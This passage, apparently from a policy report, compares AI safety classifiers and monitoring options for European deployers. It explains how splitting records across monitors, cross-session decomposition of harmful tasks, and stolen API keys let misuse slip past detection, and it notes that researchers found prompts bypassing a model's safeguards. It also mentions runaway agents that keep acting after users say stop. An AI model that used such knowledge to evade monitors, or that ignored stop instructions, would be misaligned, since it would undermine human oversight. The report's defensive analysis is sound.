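| OpenAI's moderation service | Hosted | 87.5 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Google's moderation service | Hosted | 90.4 | 83.2 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
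| Perspective API | Hosted | 97.1 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 64.2 |

Every classifier did worse outside English, and the hosted services lost about as much as the self-run models or more. PolyGuard averaged 74.9 across all the multilingual and English tests in this group, compared with 67.4 for Google's service and 64.0 for OpenAI's. These results call for caution because PolyGuard's developers were testing their own product, but the independent BELLS-O test later also ranked it near the top in English. The averages include languages such as Arabic and Thai, so they give only a rough idea of performance in Europe.

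*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives separate RTP-LX scores for some European languages, but only for self-run classifiers. WildGuard, an open model that did well in the English part of BELLS-O, scored 93.9 in English but 80.3 in Spanish, 74.8 in French and 63.9 in Russian. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored between 87 and 92 in those four languages and Italian. A French hospital that compared the two only on English results could easily choose WildGuard, even though it scored much lower in French.

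But the scores for Qwen3Guard may be too high. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing classifier, reports that Qwen3Guard in loose mode scored only 52 on RTP-LX, while *OpenGuardrails* reports an average of 85 for the same model and mode on a test of the same name. The two teams probably sampled or labelled the prompts differently. This 33-point gap is larger than most of the differences between models, so a few points in a multilingual ranking are not a good reason to choose a tool.

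Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also presents its results generously. Its averages use whichever of the strict and loose modes scored better on each test, but a deployer has to choose one mode before it knows which messages will arrive.

Smaller languages have less support. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, lists the eight languages that Llama Guard supports: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A deployer who uses it for Polish or Czech has no assurance from Meta that it will work. PolyGuard covers both languages, but its training data is largely machine-translated and may not contain the slang or indirect phrases native speakers use.

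There is little evidence on German. One of the prompt-injection sets in BELLS-O mixes English and German. On that set, PIGuard caught 85% of the injections with no false alarms, while Lakera Guard caught 92% but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless texts. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in German only with general-knowledge questions, and warns that such questions don't directly measure how well the model classifies content.

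For German, however, a hosted tool isn't necessarily the safer choice. A multilingual self-run classifier would almost certainly do better than the Classic tier of Amazon's Guardrails, which doesn't support German.

### Fitting a classifier to local rules

Deployers disagree about what a classifier should flag. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) describes a test of three tools on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2% of the material as unsafe and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were in one category, "Specialized Advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Giving such advice is a large part of a therapist's work.

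A clinic could ignore that category, which would lower Llama Guard's rate to around 3%. It would be harder to add a rule the developer didn't anticipate, such as flagging patients who mention stopping a particular medicine. Classifiers that follow the deployer's own written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, can apply such a rule. Hosted tools also offer some control, such as thresholds or lists of banned topics, but the customer usually cannot retrain them.

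Mistral's own tests suggest that even a small model can follow an unfamiliar policy well. In *Shieldstral* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% F1 on a test of this ability, compared with 94.1% for the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

A later study, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), had less favourable results. It tested Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral on Bluesky posts, using the social network's own rules. Llama Guard did much worse than a general model from the same company, and it was still not easy to steer when given Bluesky's policy. Classifiers that adapt to a policy caught most of the harmful posts but flagged too many harmless ones. Social media posts differ from messages to a hospital chatbot, so the hospital cannot use either study to predict how many false alarms it will get.

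A deployer with enough data can also train its own classifier. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of carefully labelled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. A large bank may have that many old conversations and the staff to label them. A small clinic is better off writing a policy, testing it on a few hundred of its own messages and adjusting it when nurses find mistakes.

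### Running costs and updates

Self-run classifiers can be fast and cheap to run. In BELLS-O, the larger Qwen3Guard model took 0.19 seconds per prompt on a powerful graphics processor. OpenAI's moderation service took 0.34 seconds and GPT-5.2 about one second, including network time from an American server. Deployers elsewhere would get different times, but a patient waiting for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the 0.15-second difference between Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's moderation service.

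The cost per prompt of running a classifier depends on how busy the hardware is. Waibl and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 prompts with the larger Qwen3Guard model at 13 cents when the processor handled one prompt at a time, and at 0.4 cents when it handled hundreds together. They rented the processor for the second figure at $1.50 an hour. At that rate, a deployer that kept one running all year would pay about $13,000, even if few people used the chatbot. The deployer would also need staff to maintain the machine and a second one in case the first failed. OpenAI's service is free, so the hosted tool is cheaper for most small deployers.

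The smaller Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needs much less memory than the larger one and caught almost as many harmful prompts overall. But it caught only 80% of the self-harm prompts, compared with 91% for the larger model. A shop could use the smaller model to save money, but a hospital probably shouldn't, because it misses more self-harm prompts.

Models that reason about a written policy need more computing power. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to its model card, quoted by TechInformed. A good desktop computer can have such a processor, but OpenAI warns that the model may be too slow to check all the content on a large platform. OpenAI recommends it where label quality matters more than speed, or where a developer has too few examples to train a classifier.

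For its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content the slower Safety Reasoner should examine. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs after the user has received an answer. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in recent launches. A hospital could copy the two-step design on a small scale, with Qwen3Guard checking every message and gpt-oss-safeguard examining the doubtful ones.

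Hosted tools improve without any work by the customer, but they can also get worse without warning. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier. Lakera Guard had become better at catching harmful answers, but its false-positive rate on prompts had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because of an update. GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful prompts had fallen by 4.3 percentage points, although the researchers had requested the same version, and they could not find out why. OpenAI's moderation service hardly changed.

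A self-run classifier stays the same until the deployer replaces it. This makes its behaviour easier to document for an auditor, but the classifier won't be updated automatically to detect new attacks. On an air-gapped network, someone has to download the new version elsewhere, check that nobody has tampered with it and carry it across on an approved drive. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so file size is not a great obstacle. Testing the new version on local messages and setting new thresholds will usually take longer than the transfer.

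If a classifier reads a written policy, staff on a closed network can respond to some new attacks by editing that policy. According to Maginative, such changes take hours, while retraining would take weeks. But the staff first have to hear about the attack, and a hosted provider with thousands of customers is more likely to see it early.

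## What monitoring loses when records cannot be combined

A provider with thousands of customers can spot an attack early only if it can compare their records. Zero data retention (ZDR), data localisation laws and self-run classifiers all make this harder. A good self-run classifier may judge single messages as well as a hosted one, but its deployer has no records from other organisations. How much the missing records matter depends on how often misuse looks harmless when each message is judged alone.

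### Misuse that one message does not reveal

Anthropic and OpenAI both argued in 2026 that some of the most serious misuse is visible only when records are combined. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software. In a later one, the user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator could have good reasons for asking each question. Together, the questions might suggest a planned break-in, although a professional security tester might ask the same things.

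The records a detector needs depend on the misuse:

| Records combined | What may become visible | Who could combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in one session | Repeated probing of safeguards, or an AI agent that keeps acting after a user tells it to stop | Deployer or provider |
| One user's sessions | Questions that look suspicious only together | Deployer, or a provider that keeps records and can identify the user |
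| One customer's accounts | Stolen login details, or several accounts working together | Deployer or provider |
| Several customers' accounts | A group that works through many organisations | Usually only the provider |

OpenAI lists probing, coordinated accounts and runaway agents among its reasons for examining interactions together. Anthropic cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which it says its classifiers can detect only by comparing many requests. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also gave the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason to store traffic "for a meaningful period of time".

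Both companies had an interest in persuading customers, because Anthropic was justifying a retention rule that it expected them to dislike and OpenAI was promoting an alternative. They still agree about the problem and disagree mainly about whether the provider has to hold the text.

A Munich insurer that runs its own classifier can still combine its customers' sessions if it keeps logs and analyses them, but it can't compare those sessions with another insurer's.

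### An illustration of pooling

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why splitting records can hurt detection even when every monitor is equally good.

Suppose a monitor gives every request a suspicion score. Scores average 0 for ordinary users and 0.3 for a misuser, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 1 in both cases. All scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

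With one request per user, the monitor needs a threshold of 2.33 to flag only 1% of ordinary users. A misuser's request exceeds this about 2% of the time, so the monitor is barely better than chance.

If one monitor sees all 100 of a user's requests, it can add up their scores. A misuser's total is on average 100 × 0.3 = 30 points higher than an ordinary user's. The standard deviation of the total grows only to √100 = 10, because random highs and lows partly cancel out. The two groups' averages are therefore 30 / 10 = 3.0 standard deviations apart. With the threshold still 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary average, the monitor catches about 75% of misusers.

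When each user's 100 requests are split evenly among four monitors, each monitor receives 25. The misuser's total at each monitor is on average 7.5 points higher than an ordinary user's, and the standard deviation is 5, so the separation falls to 1.5 standard deviations. Because any of the four monitors can flag an ordinary user by mistake, each can flag only about 0.25% of ordinary users if the overall false-alarm rate is to stay at 1%. This raises each monitor's threshold to 2.81 standard deviations above the ordinary average. Each monitor then catches the misuser about 9.6% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.096)⁴, or about 33%.

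The same method gives the results for other splits:

| Separate monitors | Requests each receives | Misusers caught at a 1% overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75% |
| 2 | 50 | 54% |
| 4 | 25 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 1 | 3% |

If each of the four monitors kept the original threshold of 2.33, together they could catch about 60% of misusers, but they would also flag nearly 4% of ordinary users. The comparison therefore has to hold the false-alarm rate constant. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) takes the same approach, because a deployer can stop or investigate only a small part of its harmless traffic. The paper allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. Even 1% can be a lot. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 users were misusers, the pooled monitor would catch 75 of them and flag about 1,000 innocent people.

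The result assumes that the misuser spreads the requests evenly, that every request is equally suspicious, and that the pooled monitor knows they all come from one person. If the misuser uses only one deployer's chatbot, that deployer has all 100 requests and loses nothing by working alone.

The assumption of independence matters most. Some honest people, such as security researchers, ask suspicious-looking questions every day, and adding up more of their requests doesn't make them look innocent. If people's long-run average scores varied with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the pooled monitor would catch about 16% of misusers, and splitting the records would reduce detection by much less. The 42-point gap between one monitor and four therefore shows how pooling can help, but it is not an estimate of how much detection European deployers lose.

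### Campaigns found through linked accounts

Providers' threat reports show that investigators link accounts in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several criminal groups that the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The groups used different tools and seemed unconnected, but Anthropic compared their methods and aims and concluded that they were part of one operation.

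During these break-ins the attackers also stole AI access keys. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Someone with a stolen key can send requests straight to the provider, bypassing the deployer's own software. A classifier run by the deployer would never receive those requests, and the deployer might notice only an unusual bill.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a set of accounts that posted criticism of the United States under invented American and Chinese-immigrant identities. The accounts also used ChatGPT to tidy lists of usernames and polish work reports about the operation. Many office workers make similar requests, so a reviewer who saw only these requests would probably have thought them harmless.

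Investigators can sometimes link an account to known hacking activity without the text of its prompts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts that overlapped with hacking groups already known to security companies. In at least one case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's data residency commitment does not cover account data, so a deployer's choice of region should not prevent this kind of match.

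Other investigations require records of past activity. When Anthropic discovered an AI-assisted espionage campaign in 2025, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. If the company had deleted every prompt immediately, its investigators would have had far less evidence.

Providers' own records are incomplete too. In February 2026 Anthropic described networks of fraudulent accounts that resold access to Claude and spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. Since AWS does not share its Claude Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, a similar network today could leave records that no single company holds in full. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models, so pooling all of OpenAI's records would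 not have revealed the resulting videos.

The companies wrote these reports and chose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones, not typical misuse. It also reports that it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using automated safeguards and human investigations. The total does not separate out the bans that depended on comparing accounts, or those a deployer could have made alone. The reports are good evidence that linking accounts can expose a campaign, but not of how many campaigns would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

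### Tests on simulated misuse

Researchers can compare detectors with and without combined records if they create the misuse themselves. Isak and Dressman (2026) made this comparison in *Magnet*, using 336 scenarios and the same language model in each detector. One detector judged every session separately. Another, Magnet, checked each session against an expert-written list of harmful capabilities, such as having a working phishing page. It then combined the results for each user and raised an alarm when the user had gathered enough components of an attack.

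The detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Their F1 scores were 61% and 84%. The published percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, with the per-session detector catching 75 attacks and raising three false alarms, and Magnet catching 126 and raising six. Magnet's advantage is large, but some of it may come from flagging people more readily.

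Magnet counts components, whereas the monitor in the illustration averages scores, so splitting the records could hurt Magnet more. If Magnet needed three components to raise an alarm and three deployers each had a record of only one, none of them would get an alarm.

Isak and Dressman also tested a detector that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history. It caught 72.0% of the attacks, almost as many as Magnet. They took the idea from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, Intrinsec AI, 2026), a benchmark of 26 kinds of attack. A provider might therefore get most of the benefit of pooling from a small part of the text, though those 20 messages could be the ones a hospital least wants to send abroad.

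These tests favour the combined detectors in some ways. Isak and Dressman studied only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices, and assumed that each attacker kept a single user ID and didn't adapt to the detector. Magnet can recognise only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. The paper names no funder. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes another way to search for related requests. It states that its experiments don't establish how common such attacks are in real use, and that coverage will have gaps when one person's identity is split among several providers.

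A monitor that sees the whole record may still raise the alarm too late. Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. Some of the transcripts showed harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps. Given a whole transcript, monitors that judged the agent's actions ranked a random harmful one as more suspicious than a random harmless one about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before it completed the task. The study used single transcripts, so it does not measure the effect of pooling records across accounts. It suggests that stored records may be more useful for banning a misuser than for preventing the first harm.

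Nobody has published a measurement of how much misuse a deployed AI system's monitors miss because they can't combine records. A large provider could make one by taking campaigns it has already confirmed, dividing the old logs by region or customer, and rerunning its detectors at the same false-alarm rate. This would leave out campaigns the provider never found, but it would be much better evidence than an invented score or a simulated attacker.

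### Data localisation and ordinary cybersecurity

Cybersecurity companies have faced a similar problem for longer, since they also compare records from many customers to recognise attackers. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) argue in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* that localisation harms security by making it harder for an organisation to manage its own security across borders, limiting which outside security services it can buy, and interfering with sharing information about threats. They value the global market for outside security services at roughly $300 billion a year, and warn that organisations in a region with strict localisation would lose access to the best ones.

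Swire and Kennedy-Mayo also found that localising personal data would negatively affect 13 of the 14 groups of security controls in ISO 27002, an international standard. They worked through the standard and judged where a ban on transfers would cause difficulties. They did not compare the number of break-ins in countries with and without such laws. They also counted a control the same whether it would become slightly less convenient or unworkable. *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the methods of attackers and defenders, cites the result.

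Swire and Kennedy-Mayo's other positions are also relevant. Swire is a professor at Georgia Tech, senior counsel at the law firm Alston & Bird and research director of the Cross-Border Data Forum, where Kennedy-Mayo is a senior fellow. According to the Forum's summary of their work, *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, their main target is "hard" localisation, which prohibits transfers to other countries. The GDPR usually sets conditions on transfers rather than banning them, so the argument applies only partly to a private company in Munich. It fits better where a law forbids exporting data altogether.

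The studies also concern ordinary cybersecurity, not AI safety tools. The argument about sharing information carries over well, because an AI provider that can't compare customers has the same difficulty as a security company that can't. The argument about losing the best services is weaker for classifiers that judge single messages, since some of the best in the BELLS-O test have open weights.

### What a local monitor knows

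A deployer has information about its users that the provider lacks. A bank knows which employees it has authorised to test its security this week, and a hospital knows which of its users are toxicologists. Either can recognise an honest user whose questions would look alarming to the provider, or notice that a payroll clerk has started asking about network passwords.

Local knowledge of users could make up for the loss of pooling. In the illustration, suppose this knowledge let each of the four monitors separate a misuser's requests from ordinary ones by 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.3. Together they would then catch about 75% of misusers at the same overall false-alarm rate, as many as the single monitor that pools everything without this knowledge. We don't know whether local knowledge helps that much in practice, and it helps only if someone uses it. A large bank already has staff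 who watch for misconduct by insiders, but a small clinic may have nobody to read the alerts.

Some deployers also have legal reasons to review flagged conversations themselves. Anthropic reports that many of its customers in regulated industries wanted their own employees to do this review, because strict rules govern who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. These employees already have the training and clearance.

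When a provider pools logs, a thief who breaks into its store could obtain messages from thousands of organisations, and an American warrant could cover whatever the provider still holds. Separate stores limit how much a single theft or warrant can expose, although a small deployer may protect its store less well than a large cloud company would.

Providers and deployers could share signals instead of text. OpenAI is testing a system in which software examines conversations and the company receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. In the illustration, if each of the four monitors sent a central office the total of each user's scores, the office could add the four totals and catch the full 75% of misusers without receiving any messages.

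Sharing only a yes-or-no signal from each monitor would recover half of the loss. Each monitor could lower its threshold until it flagged about 4.2% of ordinary users, and the office would act only when at least two of the four monitors flagged the same person. The overall false-alarm rate would stay at 1%, and the office would catch about 54% of misusers.

Both methods require the office to know that four records belong to the same person, so the monitors would have to share an identifier such as an email address. A suspicion score attached to a patient's email address is still personal data, so the GDPR's transfer rules apply if it leaves Europe. At level 2 and above of the European Commission's proposed cloud law, the office that combined a hosted tool's scores would probably have to be in the EU.

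## What European deployers have chosen, from surveys and procurement

The loss of pooled records matters only if deployers leave hosted tools. Many European organisations want to depend less on American cloud companies, but very few plan to leave them completely. The main surveys of 2025 and 2026 measure this for cloud services in general, and none of their published results covers classifiers, moderation services or abuse monitoring. In June 2026 an American export order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 19 days, which gave deployers another reason to leave, unrelated to who can read their data.

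### What the surveys asked

Bitkom's *Cloud Report 2026* (2026) is the most detailed survey. Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, surveyed 603 companies with at least 20 employees by telephone between the end of March and mid-May 2026. Executives and heads of IT answered, and Bitkom weighted the results to represent German business. Gartner (2025), which sells research to technology buyers, surveyed 241 IT leaders in Western Europe online in mid-2025. IDC's *Digital Sovereignty in Europe in 2025* (2025) reports on the market research firm's own survey but does not give the number of respondents. Proton, which sells email and file storage as an alternative to American services, surveyed 1,500 businesses in Britain, France and Germany, according to TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch*.

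| Survey | Question | Share answering yes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | Has the company ever changed cloud provider? | 34% of cloud users | Completed moves, in any direction |
| Bitkom | If not, does it intend to? | 20% of cloud users | Intention |
| Gartner | Will geopolitics increase your reliance on local or regional clouds? | 61% | Expectation |
| IDC | Do you plan to stop using global clouds and work only with local ones? | 4% | Intention |
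| Proton | Would you switch to a sovereign provider if you lost American services? | 67.8% | Reaction to a hypothetical event |

Gartner's 61% and IDC's 4% are compatible, because a company can add a local provider and keep its global one. Proton's figure is weak evidence of what businesses will do while their American services still work, because a business that has lost its email has to find a new supplier anyway. Proton also has a commercial interest in the result. Only Bitkom's 34% measures what companies have already done, and it includes any that switched from a German provider to an American one.

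Bitkom found that many companies use American cloud providers but would prefer German ones. Among companies that use or are considering cloud services, 71% have an American provider but only 8% would prefer one, while 53% have a German provider and 91% would prefer one. One reason is that 43% of all companies see no equivalent European alternative for their needs. Among cloud users, 59% named lock-in, such as difficulty exporting data, as an obstacle to switching, and 43% said they were satisfied with their provider.

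Bitkom also asked what companies would give up for a cloud that processed their data only in Germany and protected it from foreign access. A quarter would wait longer for new features, but only 12% would pay 10 to 20% more. Overall, 37% would accept some disadvantage and 58% would accept none, down from 65% a year earlier. So the preference for German providers is getting stronger, but most companies still care more about price and quality.

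Surveys about switching miss deployers that choose a European service from the start. Gartner (2026) forecast that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026. It expected 80% of sovereign cloud spending worldwide to come from new digital services or older systems rather than from work already running on a global cloud. A hospital that builds its first chatbot on a German cloud would add to this growth without having switched from an American provider.

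German companies' AI choices also differ from their preferences. In Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), 93% of companies said they would prefer an AI provider from Germany. About a year later, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said German business still relied almost exclusively on American AI applications.

### Moving the model and moving the safety tool

The Bitkom question closest to safety tools is about security software, which probably covers products such as virus scanners and firewalls. Bitkom found that 48% of companies run such software in the cloud and 67% could see themselves doing so within five years. This suggests that German companies are moving towards hosted security tools, though not necessarily American ones. Hale (2026) reported a claim that sovereignty is becoming a factor in which security products companies buy, in *European firms are ditching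 US cybersecurity firms*. Both trends could be real if companies are replacing American hosted tools with European ones.

Neither trend shows what deployers do with classifiers, because deployers can change where their model runs and which safety tool they use separately. Suppose the Munich insurer starts running an open model on its own machines but still sends every message to OpenAI's free moderation service. A cloud survey might count it as having left its American provider, even though an American company still receives its customers' messages. If the insurer instead kept its model on Azure and replaced a hosted moderation service with Qwen3Guard, the same survey would record no change.

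A survey could settle what European deployers have chosen by asking which classifier they use, who runs it, what it replaced and why they changed. It would also have to ask whether they have turned off their provider's abuse monitoring, since a deployer can do that without moving any data or systems.

### What public bodies have bought

IDC describes several German government decisions from 2025, which show that "sovereign" purchases can involve very different degrees of separation from American companies.

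In June 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein introduced OpenTalk, a videoconferencing system from the Berlin company Heinlein Support, in all its agencies. The case is evidence about office software, not AI oversight, because a videoconferencing system doesn't need a classifier to check prompts.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), signed a cooperation agreement with AWS before the company launched its European Sovereign Cloud, and it is working with Google on secure cloud services for government agencies. An agency that chose AWS's sovereign cloud for a chatbot would still have to confirm that Amazon's Guardrails filter works there in German.

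The German military plans to use an air-gapped version of Google's cloud. Software on such a network can't call an externally hosted moderation service, so any classifier has to run on the network itself. Google could still supply the classifier, and the military would operate it. Like the S3NS arrangement in France, this setup uses American software without giving the American company access to the data.

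These cases show that German authorities treat where software comes from and who controls its operation as separate questions. IDC does not mention safety screening in any of them, but if the authorities applied the same reasoning to safety tools, many could keep using an American-built classifier as long as its provider had no access to their traffic.

In 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was moving towards an American hosted service. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been in talks to give ENISA access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. ENISA evidently considered the model's abilities worth depending on an American company, but days later the American government cut off foreign access.

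### The export order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past some of Fable's safeguards. In response, the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

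American officials considered this a serious security problem. According to press reports summarised in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, they first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone. A senior White House official later called export controls a last resort, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for all customers. Its other models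 remained available.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that other models could do similar work and that the order took a good tool away from defenders.

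European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded on 14 June that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the case showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, Reuters reported in *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. The next day, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026). The Commission also held talks with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House refused.

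On 26 June, the American government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were over 100 of them, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

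Some European deployers may have waited longer for Fable to be restored, because a deployer that needs to run Claude in a European region has to buy it from AWS, Google or Microsoft. On 30 June Anthropic gave a date for restoring Fable in its own products, but promised only to restore it on those three companies' clouds "as quickly as possible".

Fable 5 also came back with a different safety filter. Anthropic had worked with the US government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards for testing. European programmers got the stricter filter because of negotiations between an American company and its government.

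### Was it a "kill switch" against Europe?

Many European politicians described the order as proof that Washington could and would switch off technology Europe depends on. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable on how to respond. According to *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the cable denied that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, amounted to a kill switch. It also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures that restrict American companies.

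Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, also rejects the idea that the order was aimed at Europe. In his view, officials wanted the models offline for everyone, and export controls were the strongest legal tool they could use immediately. Emergency economic powers would have required the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that came largely from abroad. He argues that the order named foreigners because export law restricts what they may receive, even inside the United States, but offers no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American product at home.

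Christakis's account explains why the government apparently didn't mind American users losing access too, but it relies on press reports of private conversations. The government's motive also matters less to a hospital than the length of the outage. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, since one government's decision was enough to withdraw the models from everyone.

In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, expected the short-term harm to be small because other models could do most of the same work and European public administration did not yet depend heavily on American models. Access was restored quickly, which supports this assessment. But a deployer can't count on the next outage being as short, or on having a replacement ready.

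### When the safety check disappears

The usual protections against foreign access to data do not stop a provider from cutting off its service. Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves little data for an American court to demand, and customer-held keys can keep stored text unreadable, but an American provider can still be ordered to stop serving foreigners. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting data and computing power in France would not prevent a cut-off of American services either, although it might give France some leverage in negotiations.

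A self-run classifier protects against both risks. The text it checks stays with the deployer, and nobody can remotely switch off weights the deployer has already downloaded. An export order could still stop the deployer from getting new versions. The French council also worries about growing American distrust of open-weight models, which could reduce their supply.

The June order covered two AI models but no separate moderation services. It could still have disabled a safety check, because deployers can use a general model as a classifier, as Waibl and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. A deployer using Fable 5 this way would have lost its check on 12 June.

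A deployer that moves its chatbot's model to Europe for the sake of sovereignty but keeps an American classifier creates a new risk, because the chatbot can keep running unchecked if the classifier's provider goes offline. If that provider also supplied the model, the chatbot would stop.

The deployer has to decide in advance whether the chatbot should then stop or continue unchecked. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example gets 50 harmful messages a day and its hosted classifier catches 45. Running the chatbot unchecked for 19 days would let through 19 × 45 = 855 harmful messages that the classifier would have caught. A self-run backup that caught only 40 a day would stop 760 over the same period, so even a backup clearly worse than the main tool would prevent most of the additional misses.

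For some harms, deployers may have no good alternative to American tools. Even a very good open text classifier can't replace a tool that recognises illegal images. The French council says, without giving figures, that American companies control most tools for fighting child abuse images, disinformation and online violence, and that most of these tools are proprietary. It mentions ROOST, an initiative that develops open-source safety tools, as an attempt to change this.

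A backup also takes preparation. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies after the order, recommends finding every internal tool that calls an affected model, including tools that reach it indirectly or automatically switch to the newest model. It warns that a substitute may need its own review, because data rules, promises to customers or validation requirements could rule it out. For a safety classifier, the deployer would also have to test the backup on its own messages and choose a threshold before an outage begins. Many businesses probably could not do this quickly, since fewer than half of those in Proton's survey had a tested and documented continuity plan.

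### Other reasons to run a classifier locally

A deployer may run its own classifier because of cost, speed, tuning, confidentiality or bargaining power rather than foreign law.

Hosted tools are usually cheaper for small deployers, but a large bank that keeps its own graphics processor busy could save money by running a classifier locally. Rising prices may also make local tools more attractive, as 64% of cloud users in Bitkom's survey reported higher operating costs in 2025. Wintergerst argues that smaller, specialised models are enough for many tasks and cheaper to use.

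A local classifier might save 0.15 seconds per message, which matters little for a chatbot but adds up to 30 seconds for an AI agent that needs 200 checks in a row. A deployer with unusual rules might also want a classifier that it can retrain. These reasons apply to American companies as much as to German ones.

Confidentiality is harder to separate from jurisdiction. In Bitkom's survey, 87% of companies considered protection against unauthorised access by the cloud provider essential, while 61% said the same of the provider's home country. A company that doesn't want any outsider to read its messages would not be satisfied even with a German hosted classifier. Customers who object to providers keeping their prompts have the same concern.

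IDC's survey gives more support to the legal explanation, because it found that protection against foreign data requests had become the main reason European organisations want sovereign cloud services. Gartner's analyst Rene Buest said that many Western European organisations can't put all their systems in a non-European cloud because of regulations, customer demands or their role in critical infrastructure. Regulation can also affect organisations indirectly, through their customers. For example, a supplier to a German hospital might run its own classifier because of a rule that binds only the hospital.

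Finally, a deployer may want a local classifier so that it can negotiate better terms with its model provider. In Bitkom's survey, 37% of companies considered it essential to be able to change providers easily. A classifier that works with any model makes switching easier because the deployer can keep its safety rules and thresholds. Even a deployer that stays can use the option of switching to ask for a lower price or less data retention.

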